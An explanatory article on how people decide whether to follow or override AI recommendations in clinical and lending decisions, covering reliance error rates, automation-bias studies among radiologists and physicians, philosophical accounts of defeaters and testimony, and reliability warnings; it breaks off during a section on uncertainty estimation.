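# How users of AI recommendations see reasons for doubt and override the advice

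## What an override is and how to tell a good one from a bad one

In many medical and financial decisions, an AI system now recommends something, such as a diagnosis, a drug dose or the refusal of a loan, and a person responsible for the case accepts the recommendation or decides otherwise. Researchers study whether people notice when a recommendation is wrong, and whether they then act on what they noticed. This research has roots in aviation, where human-factors researchers first described excessive deference to automation, and in psychological experiments on how people take advice from one another.

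Radiologists grade screening mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, in which category 2 means a benign finding and category 4 means a suspicious one that normally leads to a biopsy. If a mammogram shows a suspicious mass but the software displays a 2, the radiologist can enter a 2, and the woman goes home until the next screening round, or enter a 4 against the software's advice.

The 2 on the screen is a recommendation, which is an AI output that tells a user what to believe or do in a particular case, or suggests it. Entering a 4 is an override, a final decision that departs from the recommendation. Overrides can be partial, as when a doctor accepts the drug a system proposes but halves the dose. Language models make partial overrides common because their answers run to several paragraphs and, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance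 to Build Human-Compatible AI*, can be partly correct. A user who keeps the diagnosis but drops the proposed test has followed one part of the advice and overridden another, and a researcher has to score the two parts separately.

If the radiologist enters the 2, that is overreliance, which means following a wrong recommendation. Underreliance means overriding a correct one. Both terms describe what a person did, regardless of how they felt about the machine. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option. A questionnaire about trust would not show that this client relied on the advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without weighing the evidence against it, and it is one of several causes of overreliance. A radiologist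 who studied the mass for ten minutes and then wrongly agreed with the software has overrelied without showing automation bias.

### Two error rates

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the user follows it or overrides it, so there are four possible outcomes. Following right advice and overriding wrong advice are the outcomes to aim for. The rates of the two errors are conditional probabilities (the vertical bar means "given that"):

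overreliance = P(user agrees with AI | AI wrong)

underreliance = P(user disagrees with AI | AI right)

According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), one common definition of "appropriate reliance" is that the user agrees with the AI whenever it is right and disagrees whenever it is wrong. The rates of rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice would then both be zero. Real users don't achieve this, so in practice it matters how a change to the interface or workflow affects the two rates.

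Suppose a user at a hospital or bank gets yes-or-no recommendations from a system in 100 cases, and the system is right in 80 of them. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right one. The hospital or bank then adds a display that warns of possible errors, and the same user works through a comparable set of cases.

| Outcome | Before the warning display | With the warning display |
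|---|---|---|
| AI right, user follows | 72 | 60 |
| AI right, user overrides | 8 | 20 |
| AI wrong, user follows | 8 | 5 |
| AI wrong, user overrides | 12 | 15 |
| Right final decisions | 84 | 75 |

Overreliance fell from 40% (8 of 20) to 25% (5 of 20), so the display would look like a success if an evaluation reported only this rate. But underreliance rose from 10% (8 of 80) to 25% (20 of 80). The user caught 3 more mistakes but rejected 12 more correct recommendations. Before the change, the user got four more cases right than the AI would have alone; afterwards, the user got five fewer. The example illustrates a complaint in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers often conflate reliance with the quality of decisions. Any test of a warning, an explanation or a new workflow therefore has to report both error rates.

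In a two-answer task, a user improves on the AI only if more than half of their overrides reject wrong recommendations. Before the display, 12 of 20 overrides did so, and afterwards 15 of 35 did. Improving on the AI is harder when it is more accurate, because there are fewer wrong recommendations to catch and more right ones to reject by mistake.

The user in the example also became no better at telling good advice from bad. At first the user overrode 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, and with the display those figures rose to 75% and 25%. The gap stayed at 50 points, so the user had only become more willing to override in general. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates these two things by comparing a real user with a perfectly rational decision-maker facing the same task. It splits the user's shortfall into a part that comes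 from following the AI too often or too seldom and a part that comes from failing to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. A general reminder to be careful can correct the first part, but the second calls for something that lets the user see which recommendation is wrong.

For the same reason, the number of overrides alone reveals little about how good they were. Someone who overrides 20 of the 100 recommendations may have overridden all 20 wrong ones, for a perfect score, or 20 right ones, for a score of 60. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that an override rate near zero in a hospital may reflect uncritical acceptance, but also an accurate model or an easy mix of cases.

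The tally counts every mistake as equally bad, but mistakes in real decisions are rarely equally harmful. The display prevented 3 cases of following a wrong recommendation and caused 12 of overriding a right one. It would therefore reduce total harm if following a wrong recommendation were more than four times as harmful as overriding a right one. That may well be true when the first error means a missed cancer and the second an unnecessary biopsy. Whether the display makes decisions better or worse thus depends on how harmful each error is, and an evaluation that gives both error rates lets readers judge this for themselves. When there are more than two possible answers, as on the BI-RADS scale, a user can also reject a wrong category and choose another wrong one, in which case the override was warranted but the decision is still bad.

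Deciding case by case whether to override the AI helps only when something in the case reveals the error. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person might learn to recognise, from random errors, which do not. If every error is random, the best policy is to always follow the AI when it is more accurate than the user on average, and never to follow it when it is less accurate. The table counts a lucky guess against the AI as a good override, but luck cannot be repeated reliably. To make good overrides repeatedly, a user needs a reason for doubt, which philosophers call a defeater. It may be a reason to think the recommendation is wrong, or only a reason to think it is unreliable in this case.

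### What the user thought before seeing the advice

The two rates don't measure whether the AI changed anyone's mind. A radiologist who would have entered a 2 anyway and one who was about to enter a 4 until the software displayed a 2 both count as overreliant. Schemmer and colleagues consider the difference ethically and scientifically important, because the second radiologist was competent and would have given the right answer without the advice.

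Their remedy comes from the psychology of advice. The user answers first, then sees the recommendation, then gives a final answer. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the cases in which the first answer and the recommendation agree, since nobody can tell there whom the user relied on. In the cases of disagreement they compute two measures:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the user was at first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the user switched to the AI's answer.
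- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the user was at first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the user kept to the first answer.

Higher is better for both measures. Suppose that the user from the table, before the warning display, gave the right first answer in 70 cases: 55 of the 80 in which the AI was right and 15 of the 20 in which it was wrong. The user then corrected 17 of the 25 wrong first answers for which the AI had the right one, so relative AI reliance is 68%. The user kept 12 of the 15 right first answers that the AI contradicted, so relative self-reliance is 80%. The raw overreliance rate was 40%, or eight of the 20 cases in which the AI was wrong. In five of those eight, the user had already made the same mistake unaided, so the AI misled the user in only three.

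Interventions can push the two measures in opposite directions in real experiments too. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed the features behind the AI's answer, meaning that participants accepted more good corrections. But the examples lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation, meaning that participants gave up more of their own right answers.

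Asking for a first answer before showing the advice changes the task, because a person who has committed to a view may treat the advice differently from one who, like the radiologist, sees the case and the advice together. Researchers have also not settled on this method. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics and found three competing views of what the term means. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so their results may not carry over to doctors or loan officers.

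### How often professionals follow wrong advice

The best-known figures on professionals come from an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, published in 2023, which put radiologists in roughly the position described above. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

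| Experience of reader | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These results give rough estimates of both error rates. When the suggestion was right, any wrong rating was an override, so underreliance was close to 20% in every group. When the suggestion was wrong, overreliance was at most about 80% among inexperienced readers and 55% among very experienced ones. These are upper limits because some readers may have moved to a different wrong category. Experience made readers much less likely to follow wrong advice, but hardly less likely to reject right advice.

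These numbers do not apply to a working clinic. An error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, the readings had no consequences for any patient, and the readers had learned to rely on the product after it gave ten right answers in a row. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible, but not how large the effect is in routine screening. The percentages also do not show how the same readers would have rated the 12 images without a suggestion.

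*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides that comparison for another task. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans both with and without AI findings, and in some scans the AI had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated such scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the false finding. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that long experience gives full protection, and the mammography results suggest that it does not.

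Advice can also be wrong because the AI fails to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to flag, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This study was also small, and the researchers had deliberately included many errors in the test set.

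All of these experiments used systems that mark or grade an image. A randomized trial in Pakistan instead offered physicians diagnostic recommendations from a language model, ChatGPT-4o. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a protocol dated about three weeks before the trial began, describes the design. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult the recommendations alongside conventional resources. The recommendations were error-free for half of the physicians, while for the other half the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

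The preprint of the results, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports average diagnostic reasoning scores, given by three physicians who did not know which group they were grading. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group got the single most likely diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases, and the second in 76.1%. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Flawed advice could not mislead physicians who never opened it, so its effect on those who did was probably larger than the average difference.

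The trial cannot show that overreliance caused the whole 14-point difference, because no group worked without AI advice. A physician in the second group who spotted every planted error and relied on their own judgement would still have lacked the help that the first group received on those cases, and might well have scored lower for that reason alone. The trial also had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it shows that 20 hours of training did not make this group immune, but not whether the training helped. The model's age matters less than it would in a test of accuracy, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

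Deference of this kind may depend little on whether the advice comes from a machine. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, physicians received the same incorrect advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

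## How a reason for doubt defeats trust in what one is told

A doctor who follows a recommendation from software with a good record is reasonable, even when the software turns out to be wrong. A defeater can make following the recommendation unreasonable by undermining the doctor's reason for trusting the software. Philosophers' examples mostly involve coloured lights and unreliable witnesses, but the analysis applies to advice from a machine with few changes.

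### Attacking the conclusion or the evidence

The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, illustrates the standard account with an object that looks red, which gives an observer a reason to think it is red. A reason to think it isn't red is a rebutting defeater, because it counts against the conclusion itself. If the observer instead learns that red lamps are shining on the object, that is an undercutting defeater. It casts doubt on the connection between the evidence and the conclusion, since a white object would look red under those lamps too. The lamps are no reason to think the object is another colour, because red objects also look red under them.

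McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, imagines reading on BuzzFeed that a public official got someone to lie under oath. If two major newspapers independently report that the official did not, their reports rebut the story. If the reader learns that BuzzFeed relied on one anonymous source with a personal interest in the matter, that undercuts the story. One piece of information can both rebut and undercut. A radiologist who hears that the software marked this patient's harmless scar as a tumour last year has reason both to think that today's mark is wrong and to give such marks less weight.

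Sometimes the reason for doubt concerns the information the source relied on. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, Mark thinks his computer has a hardware fault because his wife told him that Peter, an expert, said so. He then finds out that she had spoken to John, who knows little about computers. Similarly, software may calculate a drug dose from a mistyped body weight. Even if the calculation is flawless and the dose is right by luck, a doctor who notices the typing error no longer has a reason to rely on the recommendation. The doctor's discovery is an undercutting defeater because the error makes the recommendation poor evidence in this case.

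Graham and Lyons, in *The Structure of Defeat*, simplify Pollock's definitions. For a person who believes some claim p:

- a rebutting defeater is a reason for that person to believe that p is false;
- an undercutting defeater is a reason for that person to believe that their reasons for p are inadequate.

Unlike Pollock's best-known definitions, this wording allows for partial defeat, in which a belief keeps some of its support. This matters for AI advice because most doubts about a system weaken its output as evidence without making it worthless.

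### What each kind of defeater does to the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to put numbers on this. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, and new evidence multiplies them by its likelihood ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more common the evidence is when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose 20% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, so the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An AI system flags one of these patients. If it flags 90% of patients who have the disease and 10% of those who don't, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. The odds then rise to 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, a probability of 69%.

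The doctor may then get a negative result from a separate test, a result twenty times as common among patients without the disease as among patients with it (a ratio of 0.05). Or the doctor may learn that the system flags sick and healthy patients equally often on this type of scanner, so the flag's true ratio is 1.

| What the doctor knows | Calculation | Odds | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
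| Symptoms only | | 0.25 | 20% |
| AI flag | 0.25 × 9 | 2.25 | 69% |
| AI flag and negative test (rebutting) | 0.25 × 9 × 0.05 | 0.11 | 10% |
| AI flag known to be worthless (undercutting) | 0.25 × 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Worthless flag and negative test | 0.25 × 1 × 0.05 | 0.01 | 1% |

The calculation assumes that, among patients with the same true condition, the test and the flag err independently. It agrees with the philosopher Richard Swinburne's description of defeaters, which Baker-Hytch and Benton quote and then criticise in *Defeatism Defeated*. On Swinburne's account, an undercutting defeater leaves the belief as likely as it was without the original evidence, while a rebutting defeater makes the belief likely to be false. The claim about rebutting defeaters holds only when the rebutting evidence is strong. A test with a likelihood ratio of 0.6 would lower the doctor's 69% to 57%, so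 disease would still be more likely than not.

An undercutting defeater is therefore no reason to believe the opposite of the recommendation. With a 20% chance of disease, this patient may well need further investigation. A doctor who hears "the software is unreliable on these scans" and sends the patient home has mistaken a loss of evidence for evidence of health. A doctor who went straight to the software's flag without assessing the symptoms also has no earlier estimate to fall back on. Designers of decision support can give users undercutting defeaters through reliability warnings, or rebutting defeaters by showing the evidence against a recommendation, and users should respond differently to the two.

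Undercutting can also be partial. If the flag's ratio on this scanner turns out to be 3 instead of 9, the probability falls to 43%, which is between the probabilities under full trust and no trust.

### When the doubt itself is mistaken

A defeater can itself be defeated. In another example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor to a factory sees what look like blue widgets, then learns that blue lamps are shining on them. The visitor carries one into ordinary light and sees that it is blue, which restores the original belief. The visitor still has every reason to believe that the lamps are blue, but this is no longer a reason to doubt the widget's colour.

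Pollock turned this into two rules for his reasoning program. An argument is defeated if an undefeated argument attacks it, and it stands if every argument that attacks it is defeated. Suppose a monitoring system warns that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a nurse remarks that the temperature sensor on that bed is faulty. The remark undercuts the warning. A technician then mentions replacing the sensor that morning, which defeats the nurse's remark, so the warning stands again.

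A user who stops at the nurse's remark will override a correct warning for what looked like a good reason. This is one way underreliance arises among careful people. But nobody can follow a chain of defeaters forever. Graham and Lyons suggest that defeaters tend to matter less the further along the chain they are, because each is harder to think of and its significance is harder to appreciate. On a busy ward, this is probably already true of the second defeater.

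### Doubts a user has and doubts a user ought to have

So far the person with the defeater has noticed it and had grounds for it. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, whose framework Graham and Lyons describe and then attack, wanted to cover cases in which one of these is missing. She distinguishes two categories:

- A psychological defeater (she also calls it doxastic, from the Greek word for belief) is a doubt or belief that a person actually has, and that indicates that another of their beliefs is false or unreliably formed. It does its work even if it is itself false or irrational.
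- A normative defeater is a doubt or belief that a person ought to have, given the evidence they possess, whether or not they have it.

Lackey illustrates the normative kind with Alice, whose normally reliable optometrist mistakenly tells her that her eyesight is almost useless. Alice dismisses the diagnosis for no good reason, walks out and sees a car accident. Her eyes are fine and the accident is real. But on Lackey's view, her belief about the accident is defeated because she should have accepted the diagnosis. A doctor who ignores a notice from the radiology department about a fault in its software would be in the same position, even if the notice later proved mistaken.

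Graham and Lyons deny that either category exists as Lackey defines it. They argue against psychological defeaters with the example of someone who believes p on strong evidence and then, through wishful thinking or a brain tumour, comes to believe something incompatible with p. Lackey's definition implies that the well-supported belief has lost its justification. Graham and Lyons reply that consistency requires the person to give up one of the conflicting beliefs, and that the groundless one is the obvious choice. They compare this person to someone who irrationally believes that a tank of piranhas is a hologram. Putting a hand in the tank makes sense given that belief, but it doesn't follow that doing so is rational.

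Some other philosophers side with Lackey. Alvin Plantinga holds that someone whose cognitive disorder makes them believe their head is made of glass can no longer rationally believe that it is flesh and bone. William Alston finds this counterintuitive and holds that a belief can defeat others only if it has some positive standing itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bergmann accepts Alston's point as advice about which belief to give up, but maintains that an irrational doubt still removes justification for as long as the person has it.

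Graham and Lyons have the more useful view for judging overrides. A loan officer who believes without evidence that the bank's scoring model is rubbish will override it often. The belief explains the overrides but doesn't make any of them a good decision. In *Defeat*, Simion calls this "mere doxastic defeat", a loss of belief or confidence that leaves the justification unchanged.

On normative defeaters, they agree that ignored evidence can defeat a belief, but they object to explaining this through a duty to believe something else. In their example, Edwina phones David from outside to say that it is raining, and then Fiona phones to say that it isn't. David has no reason to trust one over the other. Lackey's definition implies that he ought to believe Fiona, since otherwise he would have no normative defeater, but plainly he should suspend judgement. The conflicting evidence is enough to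 defeat his belief that it is raining. Likewise, a doctor whose two equally reliable systems disagree should believe neither and look for something else to decide the case.

Philosophers disagree about whether a belief can lack justification because of evidence the person should have but doesn't. Simion describes a doctor close to retirement who has stopped reading about his field and still believes that stress causes stomach ulcers, although it is common knowledge that bacteria do. She argues that his belief lacks justification because he could easily have learned better and, as a doctor, should have. Graham and Lyons count only what follows from the mental states a person is already in, because otherwise an unopened encyclopedia on a shelf would give its owner reasons to believe everything in it. Simion objects that this excuses both the doctor and a sexist scientist who stops listening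 whenever a woman speaks and so never takes in a colleague's proof that his experiment was flawed.

Simion's objection seems right for professionals. A hospital that buys a system for reading scans usually receives documentation on which patients it works for, and a radiologist who never read the documentation can't plead ignorance when the system fails on a child. But how much a user has to find out depends on the job, and no general theory of defeat settles that.

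The case is harder when users don't know what their own judgement rests on. McGrath discusses Scott Sturgeon's example of a milk taster who thinks she judges milk by taste but in fact goes entirely by smell. Someone tells her, wrongly, that she is hallucinating smells. Sturgeon concludes that she may go on believing the milk is fine, because an undercutting defeater works only if the person believes she used the discredited source. McGrath replies that Sturgeon has identified a separate kind of defeat, which comes from a reason to think that one's belief has an unreliable basis, whatever that basis really is. McGrath argues that Pollock's account, which doesn't require such a belief about sources, is roughly right for conclusions people infer from evidence.

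A radiologist who glanced at the software's mark before studying the scan may be like the milk taster. She thinks the judgement is her own, so when she learns that the software fails on such scans, the news seems irrelevant to her. But if her judgement rests on the mark, then on Pollock's account the news undercuts it without her noticing.

### An objection to the whole idea

Baker-Hytch and Benton doubt that defeat, as philosophers usually understand it, ever happens. On the usual view, a person can lose knowledge by acquiring a reason for doubt, even a misleading one. Suppose a visitor sees red widgets in good light and so knows that they are red. An employee then says, falsely, that red lamps are shining on them. The usual view implies that the visitor can stop knowing that the widgets are red because of what the employee said.

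Baker-Hytch and Benton argue that the probabilistic account above cannot explain why news about the lamps defeats the visitor's knowledge. If the visitor's evidence includes the fact that the widgets are red, then the probability that they are red, given that evidence, is 1, and no further information can lower it. If the evidence is only that the widgets *look* red, news about the lamps can lower the probability. But then the original evidence was too weak to give knowledge, because it fits the hypothesis that the widgets are not red but merely look red at least as well as the hypothesis that they are red. The first hypothesis makes it certain that the widgets look red, and the second cannot make it any more likely.

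Defining knowledge by the reliability of the process that produced the belief doesn't help either. Good eyesight in good light is no less reliable because someone lies about the lighting. Baker-Hytch and Benton therefore explain differently why the visitor should give up the belief. One ought to believe only what one knows, and a person trying to follow this rule will drop any belief they come to think isn't knowledge. A visitor who accepts what the employee says but keeps believing that the widgets are red is being unreasonable, but may still know that they are red.

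This dispute matters little for users of AI advice. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 9 gave the doctor only a 69% probability of disease, not knowledge of it, and decisions about further tests depend on probabilities. The doctor's evidence is that the system flagged the patient. This is an appearance in Baker-Hytch and Benton's sense, so later information can change its weight. Their alternative is also awkward as a guide for users. Someone stubborn enough to dismiss a sound warning, and so never come to think that they lack knowledge, doesn't break the rule about dropping beliefs, though they would still be at fault for believing something they didn't know.

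### Trust by default or trust for a reason

Defeaters remove an existing justification for a belief. Philosophers disagree about where that justification comes from when the belief rests on testimony, meaning what someone else has said.

David Hume thought that people are entitled to believe a report only if experience has taught them that such reports are usually true. This view is called reductionism because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and inference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* sets out the implied argument: a speaker tells me p; this speaker, or people like them, have generally been reliable about such things; so they are probably reliable now; so p. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, replied that children trust what they hear before they have any such experience, and that if trust came from experience, it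 would grow with age instead of being strongest in childhood. On his view, called non-reductionism, people are entitled to accept testimony unless there is reason to doubt it, much as they accept what they see.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes non-reductionism as the default rule that, under normal conditions, a hearer may properly accept an assertion unless they have a special reason to object. The hearer doesn't have to search for such reasons. Supporters argue that people could hardly live otherwise, because they can seldom check a stranger's honesty or competence before following directions to a petrol station. Critics object that the rule permits gullibility. Lackey imagines someone finding what seems to be a diary in English, dropped by an alien, about life on another planet. The finder has no idea whether aliens write ironically,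 or whether the marks mean in the alien's language what they mean in English, and Lackey thinks that believing the diary would be irresponsible. Defenders of default trust can simply reject her judgment about the diary. Elizabeth Fricker, whose position is close to Lackey's, holds that hearers have a duty to watch the speaker for signs of untrustworthiness.

The reductionist thus requires a user to have evidence that an AI system is reliable on similar cases before trusting its advice. The non-reductionist requires only that the user respond to reasons for doubt that come up, and Fricker's duty would also require the user to watch for them.

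Is an AI recommendation testimony? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines testimony as an assertion by a speaker, and ties it to a practice in which people who say false things owe others an apology or an excuse, which nobody expects from a scoring model. Some philosophers also think testimony calls for more caution than perception because speakers can lie. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply that the capacity to deceive can't be essential to testimony, since a reliable robot without free will could conceivably testify. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether AI systems can be epistemic authorities, meaning sources substantially better placed than oneself to get at the truth in some domain. Some definitions require an authority to have beliefs and to be able to give reasons. Lange finds it very plausible that some AI systems already act as authorities,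 and he counts this against those definitions.

A risk score or a mammogram category is better compared to an instrument reading. A thermometer reading is informative because of how the device works, and a nurse needs some reason, such as a calibration record, to think that it works. Reductionists ask for a similar kind of reason before trusting what someone says. The default rule was not meant for this situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with everyday facts from strangers, such as the time or a street direction, and sets aside cases in which the hearer credits the speaker with expertise. The comparison with instruments is less clear for language models because their answers have the form of assertions. Readers may trust them as they would trust a person, but without the practice of apology and blame that makes such trust reasonable.

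If a hospital has not measured a system's accuracy on its own patients, users there also have to rely on human testimony, in the form of the developers' claims about accuracy. A developer's financial interest in a favourable figure is an undercutting defeater of the kind that ordinarily applies to human testimony.

Experience with a system can supply the evidence that reductionists want, but only after many cases. The radiologists in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues saw ten correct suggestions before the errors began. Even a system that is right only 80% of the time will start with ten correct answers in a row about one time in nine.

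### Whether a user's own judgement counts against a better source

If a user disagrees with a system they know is better than they are, should the user's own view carry any weight?

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that a reason for doubt should not defeat trust in an authority. On her view, which philosophers call pre-emption, the authority's verdict replaces one's own reasons. The main argument for pre-emption, which goes back to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is about track records. If a source is right more often than I am, I will be right more often if I always follow it than if I sometimes override it. Lange adds that the argument looks especially strong for AI systems in narrow domains, since they don't get tired and can be more accurate than any human authority.

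A simple case shows how strong it is. Let the AI be right in 90% of cases and the user in 75%, on questions with two possible answers and with errors that are independent of each other. Out of 1,000 cases:

| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 675 | 225 |
| AI wrong | 75 | 25 |

The user and the AI disagree in 300 cases, and the AI is right in 225 of these, or 75%. A user who always follows the AI gets 900 cases right. One who overrides it in a random half of the disagreements gets 825 right on average. Even if their errors aren't independent, the source that is more accurate overall is right in most of the disagreements, because in a two-answer task exactly one of the two is right whenever they disagree.

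Lackey and Christoph Jäger defend the rival total evidence view, on which the authority's verdict is a weighty reason that the user combines with other reasons. In this example, it leads to the same decisions as pre-emption, because the user's 75% accuracy never outweighs the AI's 90%. But the user's confidence differs. A user who discards their own judgement will be 90% confident in every answer, while one who keeps it will be 96% confident when they agree with the AI (675 of 700 cases) and 75% confident when they disagree. The second user therefore knows which cases deserve another test, a substantial benefit that the track-record argument leaves out.

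The user's reliability also varies from case to case. Suppose the user is right 95% of the time on one easily recognised type of lesion, while the AI stays at 90%. When they disagree about such lesions, the user is right 68% of the time. A user who has discarded their own reasons can't take advantage of this. But the advantage depends on users knowing when they are at 95%, and a user whose feeling of certainty is a poor guide to their accuracy would do better to follow Zagzebski.

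Lackey and Jäger have further arguments that don't depend on accuracy in ordinary cases. Lackey points out that people sometimes grow up trusting a corrupt authority, and if they have set aside their own reasons in its favour, they have nothing left to discover the corruption with. Jäger worries that people who replace their own grounds for a belief with a bare verdict are cut off from those grounds. Lange thinks both problems are worse with AI. A doctor who adopts an opaque diagnosis gives up medical reasons and receives none in exchange. Lange also writes that an AI system gives no signs of hesitation or self-doubt that might put a user on guard. This last claim is too sweeping, since a system can display a confidence score, but a score helps only if it tracks accuracy.

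### Four conditions for withholding deference

Lange's own proposal is a version of the total evidence view. By default, a user should defer strongly to a system that has earned the status of an authority. The user should withhold or reconsider that deference if at least one of four conditions holds:

- Domain mismatch: the question lies outside the area in which the system has a validated record, as when software validated on adults receives a child's scan.
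- Reliability undermining: there is evidence that the system has a systematic bias or keeps making the same error.
- Conflicting authority: another human or AI source of comparable reliability disagrees.
- Novel evidence: the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account, such as something the patient mentioned that isn't in the record.

In Pollock's terms, domain mismatch and reliability undermining are undercutting defeaters, a conflicting authority is a rebutting defeater, and novel evidence can be either. The user's disagreement alone is not one of these reasons for doubt. A user who is right 75% of the time is not comparably reliable to a system that is right 90% of the time, and so does not count as a conflicting authority.

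A domain mismatch can reverse the earlier result. If the software's accuracy on children's scans is only 60%, while the user's remains at 75%, then out of 1,000 such scans, only the AI is right in 150 and only the user is right in 300. The user is right in 67% of the disagreements and should normally override the AI.

But a defeater can be genuine and still too weak to justify overriding the AI. If the AI's accuracy on children's scans falls from 90% to 80% and the user's own accuracy is 75%, the AI is still right in 57% of their disagreements. A user who overrides it because "the system wasn't tested on children" will do worse than one who follows it. Overriding improves accuracy only if the AI's accuracy falls below 75%. Lange's conditions therefore identify when to reconsider, but to decide whether to override, the user also needs at least a rough idea of how far the system's reliability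 has dropped. Lange gives no method for estimating this, and users often won't have the figures.

His rule also fits poorly with the view it is meant to express. If none of the four conditions holds, the user simply defers, which in practice comes close to pre-emption with a list of exceptions. And the condition about novel evidence is easy to satisfy if nobody can tell what an opaque system took into account. A doctor who wants to override will nearly always be able to name some detail that the software might have missed. The condition would be tighter if the user had to consider whether the detail should change the answer and how often such details have done so before.

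Lange claims his account has advantages beyond accuracy. It gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral responsibility, because someone has to notice defeaters. It explains why distrust of an unproven system can be rational. And it should slow the loss of expertise, because users have to keep thinking, though only empirical evidence can show whether it does. Lange believes few current systems meet the standard for an authority, although narrow medical imaging tools with rigorous clinical validation come close.

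The condition about conflicting authorities suggests asking another doctor when a doctor and a system disagree. Lange refers to a similar argument by Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel, who favour human second opinions to resolve disagreements between AI and human experts. But a second opinion may help less than one might hope. Suppose a second doctor reviews the 300 disagreements from the first example, and this doctor is also right 75% of the time and makes errors independently of the others. If the second doctor agrees with the AI, the probability that the AI is right rises from 75% to 90%. If the second doctor agrees with the first, it falls to 50%, because the two doctors' shared opinion is then only as reliable as the AI's, and someone still has to decide between them.

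With a specialist who is right 85% of the time, the two doctors would be right in 65% of the cases in which they agree with each other against the AI. Real doctors often share their training and therefore some of their mistakes, so the second opinion probably helps less than this. The AI's 90% accuracy figure is also open to doubt. Lange cites work by Lebovitz and colleagues that criticises training and evaluating AI tools on experts' own judgements. If those judgements were often wrong, "90% accurate" means only that the software agreed with some earlier experts 90% of the time, and a disagreement between the software and a doctor may just repeat an old disagreement among doctors. A biopsy or a follow-up scan could settle such a case, but another opinion on the same image may not.

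## Warnings that the AI may be unreliable on this case

Doctors can't order a biopsy every time the software might be wrong, so many systems are designed to show which recommendations to check. In an online experiment, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed people two scores from 0 to 100 beside each magnified image of a skin lesion. The melanoma score was higher when the model rated the lesion as more likely to be melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The reliability score showed how closely the image matched the data the model had learned from. In one case the melanoma score was 98 and the reliability score only 11.

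The 11 is an undercutting defeater, so it weakens the 98 as evidence without suggesting that the lesion is harmless. The same can be true of confidence percentages, hedging phrases in a language model's answer, notices about a system's general limitations, and the flags some lenders attach to uncertain credit scores. A system can also withhold its recommendation when its confidence is too low.

For these warnings to work, the software has to estimate how uncertain its output is, and the developers have to compare those estimates with real outcomes. Someone then has to choose what level of uncertainty triggers a warning and how to display it, and the user has to interpret the warning correctly.

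### Estimating and calibrating uncertainty

The simplest estimate of a prediction's reliability is the model's own output. A melanoma score of 98 is further from the dividing line between benign and malignant than a score of 55, so it looks more certain. But a classifier produces a score for any image, including one unlike anything in its training data. The reliability score in the skin-cancer experiment is meant to catch such images. It measures how consistently, layer by layer, the network processes an image in the same way as similar training images. It can't catch every error, because a melanoma that closely resembles hundreds of harmless moles in the training data may be rated reliable and still get the wrong prediction.

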